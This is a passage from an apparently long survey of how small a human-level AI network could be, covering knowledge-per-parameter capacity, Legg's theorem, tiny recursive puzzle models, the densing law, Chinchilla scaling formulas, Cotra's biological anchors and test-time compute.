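| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 32 billion |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 40 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks lost no knowledge when each parameter took up only 8 bits. At that size, the 16 billion parameters in the second row would fill 16 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card in Byrnes's argument. Rounding to 4 bits would take more memory, because capacity falls to 0.7 bits per parameter. The network would need about 46 billion parameters, or 23 gigabytes.

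A real network would also need parameters for language and reasoning, and the lifetime estimate may be too low. But if the estimate is roughly right, storing facts alone would take a network far smaller than the largest ones.

### Does a powerful predictor have to be complex?

A theorem from 2006 seems to set a different lower limit on size. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that see the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every computable sequence whose shortest description is at most n bits long, then

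K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program equivalent to p, and c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. Predictors that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity must therefore be complex themselves, even with unlimited time and data.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats p:

1. Run p to get its prediction for the first symbol, and write down the opposite.
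2. Show p what has been written so far, get its next prediction, and write down the opposite again.
3. Continue forever.

Every prediction that p makes about this sequence is wrong. Yet a program can generate the sequence using only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's shortest description is at most K(p) + c bits long. Since p can learn every sequence that has a description of up to n bits, this sequence's shortest description must be longer than n bits, so K(p) + c is greater than n.

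The theorem does not rule out a small network that can cope with a complicated world, because it concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including the one constructed to make them fail. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same billion random digits forever, although that sequence is far more complex than the program.

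Legg also describes a single short predictor that can learn any sequence whose first n symbols take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all large enough n. It tries all short programs, so it is far too slow to use. But its existence means that sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, so nothing in ordinary life is likely to produce one.

A sequence can be designed to defeat even a predictor that has to answer quickly, because computing the sequence takes hardly longer than computing the predictions. Someone who could work out all of a person's guesses in advance could defeat that person in the same way. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a network must be more complex than the person it matches.

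For any given system of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, beyond which no one can prove that a predictor has this general power. Legg concludes that developers would have to find out by experiment.

### A small core that looks things up

If facts take up much of a large network, a smaller one might reason just as well and look up the facts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls such a network a "cognitive core". According to *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he means a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

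Karpathy went further in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of only a billion parameters. The model might have to look up the answer to a factual question, but it would recognise when it lacked the answer. Gawronsky argues in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* that this prediction has already come true.

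Karpathy does not think developers can simply train such a model on ordinary text. In July 2024, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. In his view, models therefore have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need large models to rewrite the data in a form that teaches thinking more directly.

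Experiments suggest that a network's knowledge and its reasoning are partly separable. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Tian Jin and colleagues compared language models with pruned and smaller versions of them. Removing more than about 30% of the parameters clearly damaged recall of facts from training. But models that lost 60 to 70% kept most of their ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a passage.

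In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to remove memorised material directly by deleting the parts of a network's weights that mattered to only a few training examples. The edited models could no longer reproduce most of the passages they had memorised, while their scores on logical reasoning hardly changed. They also became worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions without a text to consult. The decline in arithmetic suggests that these models rely partly on memorised sums instead of calculating the answers.

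A network that looks facts up also needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. A doctor who has never heard of porphyria, a rare disease that can cause stomach pain and dark urine, is unlikely to search for it when a patient has those symptoms. A network that had to look up every ordinary word would also be too slow to hold a conversation. The network could leave out many details, but it would still need enough broad knowledge to recognise which ones matter.

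### Seven million parameters and a puzzle

The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters and learns no language. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025, *Less is More*) designed it to solve puzzles, including those in ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC puzzle gives two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

The network works with the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of numbers z that serves as its working notes:

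1. It updates z six times, each time using x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times in all.
4. It repeats the whole process up to 16 times, starting each round with its latest y and z.

The network reuses the same two layers throughout, so one round is equivalent to passing through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and 16 rounds are equivalent to 672. This adds depth without adding parameters, as in the looped networks described earlier. During training, a program compares the network's answer with the correct one after every round, which teaches the network to improve a partly correct answer.

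Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the model solved 45% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved 16% and 1%. A 5-million-parameter version of Jolicoeur-Martineau's model, trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, solved 87% of more than 400,000 new ones. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and used fewer repetitions, accuracy on Sudoku fell to 80%, probably because the larger network fitted details specific to the few training puzzles.

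These comparisons favour the small network, which trained only on puzzles of the kind it had to solve. For ARC-AGI, its training included the example grids from the test puzzles and about 1,000 variants of each puzzle with changed colours, positions or orientations. To answer a test puzzle, it attempted all the variants and chose the most common answer.

The count of 7 million parameters also excludes the separate list of 512 numbers that the network learns to identify each variant of each puzzle. Training for ARC-AGI-1 used 960 puzzles, so with 1,000 variants of each, these lists would contain about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network itself.

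The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has checked how much the recursion contributes. It first examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter predecessor with two networks running at different speeds. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), it found that training the model to improve its answer over repeated rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The two-speed design scored only about three percentage points higher than an ordinary network of similar size. When the foundation trained HRM only on the test puzzles' examples, the model still solved 31%, compared with 41% after full training. Most of its success therefore came from studying those particular puzzles rather than from skills learned on others.

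*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), by Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues, reports a similar dependence in the newer model. The model's accuracy fell to zero when they replaced a puzzle's identifying numbers with blank or random ones. Voting among 1,000 variants added about 11 percentage points, and the model reached most of its final accuracy in the first recursion step. Unlike a person, who can solve an unfamiliar puzzle as soon as it appears, this model first has to train on the puzzle's examples.

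Larger models have since done far better. On puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private, the tiny model scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 6% on ARC-AGI-2. Nvidia's NVARC team won the foundation's 2025 contest with a system built around a 4-billion-parameter language model. The system solved 24% of that contest's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In July 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but this one is unlikely to be compact.

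The tiny model is still good evidence that a specific reasoning skill can require very few parameters if the network can use them repeatedly. It provides little evidence about people's ability to move between unrelated tasks.

### The densing law

Language models have to handle many kinds of task, and small ones have improved quickly. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues measured the improvement in *Densing Law of LLMs*, which they first released in 2024. They define the density of a model with N parameters as

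ρ = N_eff / N,

where N_eff is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to get the same scores. They estimate N_eff in three steps:

1. Train a series of small reference models in the same way, and fit a formula that predicts their loss from their number of parameters and amount of training data.
2. Fit a curve that relates loss to scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
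3. Use the curve to convert a new model's score into a loss, then use the formula to convert the loss into a number of parameters.

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months. If this continued, a 10-billion-parameter model could match the scores of today's trillion-parameter models in about 23 months.

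The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because after ten years at the same rate a network with about 50 parameters would match one with a trillion. The calculation does not show when progress will slow, or whether it will slow before small networks reach human level.

The measurement also depends on a few well-known benchmarks, and developers may train their models on similar questions. The largest reference models had fewer than a billion parameters, so estimates for better models extend the formula well beyond the range it was fitted to. Near the top of a benchmark's scale, a small rise in score can produce a huge rise in N_eff.

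Factual knowledge does not seem to follow the trend. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions that a model can answer only if it has stored the fact, such as when an obscure museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

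Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 points a month, too small a rise to distinguish from zero. If density applied to facts, they would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

Li's choice of questions makes size look somewhat more important than it is. Li sorted the questions by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection would help produce a close relationship between size and score, but it does not obviously explain why newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size.

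Extra thinking did little to make up for missing facts. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points and did not improve them on the most obscure questions. This fits the limit described earlier, that running a program for longer cannot supply information it does not contain.

### How small language models compare

Small language models can sometimes match much larger ones when the prompt or the available files contain the facts they need. Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) tested this on network administration in *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*. They asked ten questions about each of six simulated computer networks, skipping any that didn't apply. The questions included which devices had several addresses and what route a message would take between two machines. Software checked each answer against the simulated network.

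One study compared eight models of 1.2 to 14 billion parameters with two much larger ones, GLM-5 (744 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion). The study tested each model with four procedures. In the simplest, the prompt contained all of a computer network's configuration files. In the most elaborate, the model selected which files to read, and an automatic check made it read more if something was missing.

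| Model | Parameters | Correct, all files in the prompt | Correct, choosing its own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 43% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9.7 billion | 72% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 34% | 11% |
| LFM2.5-Thinking | 1.2 billion | under 10% | under 10% |

The two large models got 80% to 89% right with every procedure. Ministral 3 therefore matched a model about 70 times its size while running on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

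The result supports the idea of a cognitive core, but it also shows that looking things up is itself a skill. Llama 3.1 never opened a file when it had to choose for itself, and often gave no answer. Another small model, Granite 4, kept using its tools but read almost no configuration files, and was wrong 73% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain these failures, since Gemma 4 E4B did much better than Llama 3.1 with the same number of parameters.

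Most of the questions were also fairly easy for capable models, so differences between the best ones are hard to see. On a question that required the shortest complete list of the network's subdivisions, Kimi K2.5 was right 80% of the time and Ministral 3 63%. Most of the other small models scored below 20%.

Competition mathematics shows the same division between reasoning and knowledge. In November 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained mainly on mathematics and programming. They compared it with the version of DeepSeek R1 released that January:

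| Test | Small model | Much larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 74% (VibeThinker, 1.5 billion) | 70% (DeepSeek R1, 671 billion) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 47% (VibeThinker, 1.5 billion) | 72% (DeepSeek R1, 671 billion) |
| Network administration, best procedure | 88% (Ministral 3, 14 billion) | 88% (Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion) |
| Li's factual questions | about 40% (typical for 10 billion) and 48% (typical for 30 billion) | 83% (GPT-5.5, size unpublished) |

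The percentages for typical small models in the last row come from Li's fitted relationship between model size and score. The same relationship suggests that GPT-5.5 has the factual knowledge of an open model with roughly 5 trillion parameters, though its score is consistent with anything from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

Small models do worse than larger ones on long tasks, even when the tasks require no knowledge or planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Small models could do a single step almost perfectly, but larger models from the same family kept the total correct for many more steps.

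Small differences in reliability per step become large over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects its mistakes, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, this is about 37% if p is 99%, and about 90% if p is 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not solve this problem, but letting them think before answering did. A small model may therefore become more reliable by working more slowly.

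A person can work on one project for months. The network administration questions do not test this kind of endurance, because even the slowest procedure took only about 40 seconds on average.

### New kinds of task

Another study suggests that model size matters most when a task is unfamiliar. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The data contained 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. In one experiment, people had to work out a hidden rule for sorting shapes into two groups.

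Oh and Gobet compared their models with a reproduction of Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. With a large enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments as well as the 70-billion-parameter model did.

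They then compared eight models from two families on 18 experiments that the training data did not include. The figures below convert their results into the average probability, as a geometric mean, that a model gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Experiments | Worst of the eight models | Best of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new participants | 58% | 60% |
| New experiments | 36% | 45% |

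People's choices are somewhat random, which limits how well any model can predict them, and this may partly explain the narrow range in the first row. On the new experiments, the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Further training on the psychology data did not make up for small size. Only three of the 14 trained models predicted choices in the new experiments better than a 14-billion-parameter model without that training.

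A model that predicts people's choices may not perform as well as they do, because it can predict a mistake without being able to solve the problem. Human-level cognition also requires the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, and the small models fell behind on these. Oh and Gobet found that each doubling of the data improved predictions for familiar experiments less than the previous one, so adding more participants to the same experiments would probably help little. They did not test whether a wider range of experiments would help the small models catch up.

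## How do scaling arguments answer the question?

Many AI researchers respond to the weaknesses of small networks by building larger ones. Neural networks have improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more parameters, training data and computation. Some people conclude from this that compactness is unnecessary, because a large enough network would match people. Others use the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a network, and when developers could afford it. A third group expects researchers to build a large human-level network first and then learn how to make a small one.

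### The case for building large

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997 a program defeated the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs with hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper.

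This advice about how to do research includes no estimate of how large a human-level network must be. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that developers should therefore build in only the methods for discovering them. A system built this way would have a short learning program, but everything it discovered would have to be stored in its weights.

Gwern (2020) made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train larger versions on more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. According to the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, size is necessary, but researchers must also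 invent the parts of a mind one by one. His main evidence for the strong version was that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to do so.

Gwern explains such abilities with the example of arithmetic. A general procedure for addition probably takes up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so with little training data, memorising is the easier way to lower the loss. Text from the whole internet contains too many sums to memorise, and the general procedure takes up less room than storing them would. If he is right, large amounts of data push a network towards compact solutions to particular tasks, even when the network as a whole is large.

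Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that both brains and machines generally have wider abilities when their training involves more computation. He estimated this computation by multiplying the operations each system performs per second by the length of its training. The total is about 10¹¹ operations for a roundworm, 10¹⁷ for a honey bee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a person of about 30. From this trend, Cannell gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

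Cannell's rule is too loose to predict what a given amount of computation will achieve. Cannell himself lists the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. Grok 4's training used about 50 times as much computation as his figure for a person, by Epoch AI's estimate, yet Grok 4 did not match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. These cases don't refute Cannell, because he treats computation as a limit on ability, not a guarantee of it, but they show that the design, the data and the training also matter.

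Larger networks also face the hardware limits described earlier. Wright and colleagues expect people to use much larger networks if someone makes them affordable to run, just as people have used almost every increase in computer memory. But they calculate that a computer reading a trillion bits a second would take about 90 days to read a network of 10¹⁸ parameters once.

### The Chinchilla formula

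Researchers measure the effect of size most precisely through the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that the loss of models like GPT-3 closely followed

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Gwern applies this to GPT-3, which took 3,640 such days, and gets a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower it to 1.24.

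That formula does not separate the size of the network from the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did so in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word that a writer will choose.
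- A/N^a, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, is the extra loss from having limited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making their networks too large and training them on too little text. For a fixed amount of training computation, the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and took about the same computation to train.

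With unlimited data, the last term disappears and only the size of the network keeps the loss above E. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published graph and fitted the formula again, because the original constants did not fit well. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The extra loss from size hardly changes:

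| Parameters | Extra loss, 2022 constants | Extra loss, 2024 constants | Typical probability of the right token, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.35 | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.16 | 0.16 | 15.7% |
| 10¹¹ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 17.1% |
| 10¹² | 0.03 | 0.03 | 17.8% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 18.5% |

The data term changes much more, falling from 0.18 to 0.09 at a trillion tokens. The new constants therefore suggest that extra data helps a small network sooner, but that the network still cannot get its loss below the limit set by its size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made little difference to the main results.

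Developers now often train small networks on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small network takes less computation to run. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly a fifth more computation than training Chinchilla. With the 2022 constants, the predicted loss is 1.95 for a network like this and 1.94 for Chinchilla. With the 2024 constants, the losses are 2.02 and 1.97. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama 3 8B scored 66.6% and Chinchilla 67.5%. The comparison is not a clean test, because Llama 3 had the advantage of two more years of work on training data, but it suggests that a network almost nine times smaller can perform about as well with little extra training computation.

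### Why loss does not give a minimum size

Nobody has found a particular loss that a network must reach for human-level cognition, so the table does not show that a billion parameters are too few.

Gwern considers human-level text prediction as a possible test. Estimates going back to Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments suggest that people can predict English text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. A network that predicted as well as a person in every case, including puzzles, arguments and conversations, would have to understand what the person understands. Gwern thinks the last small improvements in prediction are the most valuable, because they depend on reasoning. He estimates that learning to match "he" and "she" to people's names would lower a network's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference.

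The same example shows that two networks with almost equal average losses can differ in a skill that affects only a few words, so average loss is a poor guide to ability. Gwern also acknowledges that a network might use all its capacity on surface details and never learn the reasoning.

People are also poor at next-token prediction, the task on which the loss is based. In *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text and compared them with language models. The people did worse than even fairly small models whose reasoning was far weaker than theirs. A network can therefore have a lower loss than a person without being as capable. A network might also be as capable as a person despite having a higher loss than today's large models.

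The minimum size for a given ability also depends on the training text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear scaling laws hold only between a network's parameters, the amount of data from one fixed source, and the loss on text from that source. A network trained on random web pages learns forum styles and celebrity gossip before any advanced mathematics, because the pages contain far more of them. A much smaller network can learn advanced mathematics if developers train it mainly on mathematical text. The essay adds that good models often predict difficult mathematics more accurately than ordinary web text, since a proof follows from its premises while a blog post could continue in many ways. It also offers a practitioner's judgement that much of the progress in small models comes from better data.

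The formula also cannot separate the effects of storage and computation, because an ordinary transformer with more parameters has more of both. A looped network would need its own fitted constants. The Chinchilla results therefore describe how one family of networks improved with one kind of training and cannot prove that a better-designed network would need as many parameters.

### The brain as a yardstick for training

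The loss does not show how much scaling would be enough, so Cotra's 2020 report estimated this from the brain instead. She asked when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's summary of the report describes six estimates of the computation required, which Cotra calls biological anchors.

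Two of them count computation that nature has already performed, either in one person's brain up to the age of 32 or in the course of evolution, as described earlier. The other four start from a model that runs at about the speed of the brain:

training FLOP = F × H × n.

F is the number of FLOPs the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. H is the number of subjective seconds needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse, and n is the number of pieces of data, each H subjective seconds long, that the model needs. H is short for a model that predicts the next word, because each prediction can be checked almost at once, but it may be years for a model that runs a company. A larger network needs more pieces of data, so n increases with the number of parameters.

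| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, H of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome-sized network, H of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, H of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, H of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors are too low. She then estimated how fast spending, chips and algorithms would improve, and chose 2050 as her median date.

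The genome anchor is the only one that assumes a compact set of weights. Its network has one parameter for each byte of the genome, or about 750 million, but computes as fast as the brain. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's preferred figure, the network would have to use each parameter more than a million times a second. Even a network this small would take a great deal of computation to train, because each piece of data would take so long to produce.

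Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the report was right about scaling but that its forecast was roughly 20 years too late. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had done little research on this number. The review estimates the actual gain at about 200% a year. Effective compute, the computation used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600.

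The models of 2025 also provide a rough test of the lifetime anchor. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. This is ten times the median for the lifetime anchor, but about a thousandth of the lowest anchor based on neural networks. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low for networks of the present kind, while the higher anchors had not yet been tested.

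In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that the lifetime anchor could still be right for a different kind of learner. He assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is unlike deep neural networks and not yet understood. He sees no reason why this algorithm should follow the scaling laws of deep networks for size and data. It would presumably learn from about as much experience as a person has, and a lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is only about 10²⁴ FLOP.

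Cotra multiplies this figure by about a thousand, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replies that Carlsmith's estimate already includes the computation needed to do a neuron's work on a chip, so the extra factor counts the same inefficiency twice. As in his argument about the gaming computer, he expects a program that uses the brain's methods to need less computation than a simulated brain. Cotra also objects that several companies could already have afforded such a cheap training run, and Byrnes answers that nobody had discovered the algorithm they would have needed.

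Byrnes does not claim that his assumptions are true, and Astral Codex Ten finds that no new approach had replaced deep learning by 2026. Even so, his objection means that scaling laws may be good evidence about how much transformers will improve as they get larger, but not about how small a learner of any design could be.

### Using more time instead of more parameters

A model can replace some of its parameters with inference compute, the computation it performs while answering. A model with 1 billion parameters can write 14 tokens with the computation that a model with 14 billion parameters needs to write one, and it uses a fourteenth of the memory.

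Two studies have measured how far extra computation during use can make up for less training or a smaller network. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained networks to play the board game Hex and found that each tenfold increase in training computation let a network play equally well with about 15 times less search during the game. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave a language model more computation for each competition mathematics problem, either to revise its answer or to search among several possible solutions. With total computation held equal, the model did better than one about 14 times its size on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems.

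Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repeated attempts help a model solve a problem only if each attempt has some chance of success. If that chance is 1%, a model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 250 independent attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues let a model attempt real programming problems up to 250 times. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

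A person or program also has to recognise the successful attempt. Automatic tests can do this for many programming problems. For mathematics problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer, or having another model pick the best one, stopped improving results after a few hundred attempts. A separate checker counts towards the size of the system. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), by Runze Liu and colleagues, reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with enough search beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. But the search relied on another network to score the steps, and the scoring networks in the study had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

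Looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, do not need a checker because they use the extra computation internally. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. The networks stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter with or without looping. Looping can therefore replace parameters that a network needs for computation but, like extra running time in general, cannot supply missing facts.

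The most capable models also depend heavily on written reasoning. A study by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in the *'AI scaling' directory*, found that without written reasoning such models succeeded half the time on problems that take people about three minutes. With reasoning and tools, the best models do software tasks that take people many hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that even very large networks get much of their ability from the steps they write out.

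### From large models to small ones

Gwern thinks it is easier to make something efficient after it exists than before. In chess, for example, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on special hardware when it beat the world champion in 1997. In 2009, the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

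Language models also now need fewer parameters to reach the same score. Chinchilla got 67.5% on MMLU in 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got about 69% with 3.8 billion, roughly an eighteenth as many. Microsoft trained it on heavily filtered web pages and on text that other language models had written, so the small model depended on larger ones. This supports the claim in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that better data explains much of the progress. The scores may exaggerate the improvement in general ability, though, since training on text chosen to resemble textbooks suits an exam.

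Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely:

| Estimate | Training computation for the same result | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (2020) | halves every two to three years | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | halves every 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | halves every 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
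| Astral Codex Ten's figure for recent years | falls to a third every year | 3 times |

The language-model estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tested the main innovations on small networks and added estimates for others, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over earlier networks grew with the amount of computation. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. This weakens the argument that gains at the frontier will automatically produce compact models.

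Gains in training efficiency also reduce a network's size by less than they reduce computation. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training computation is proportional to the square of the number of parameters. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the network can shrink only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year. At that rate, it would take more than eight years to go from a trillion parameters to 10 billion, compared with about two under the densing law. Developers can shrink networks faster by training small ones for longer and by using large ones to teach them, as they did for many recent small models.

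*Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Konwoo Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how extra computation during training can lead to a smaller network. The researchers limited the training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. Their best method combined the predictions of several separately trained networks, and did as well as a standard method would with about five times the data. They then trained a single network, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of combining networks. Their networks were small by current standards, but the experiment distinguishes the computation needed to find a good solution from the network size needed to store it.

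### How capable had frontier models become by September 2026?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's tables. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI gave OpenAI's newest model 167. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The index shows that progress has continued, but no score on it marks human-level cognition.

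ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how a system handles something new. Its interactive puzzles come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

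Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Only the 62.7% score is comparable with other models' scores, but the higher one shows how much performance can depend on software outside the network. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that fairly simple improvements in such software will make existing models much more useful for large programming tasks.

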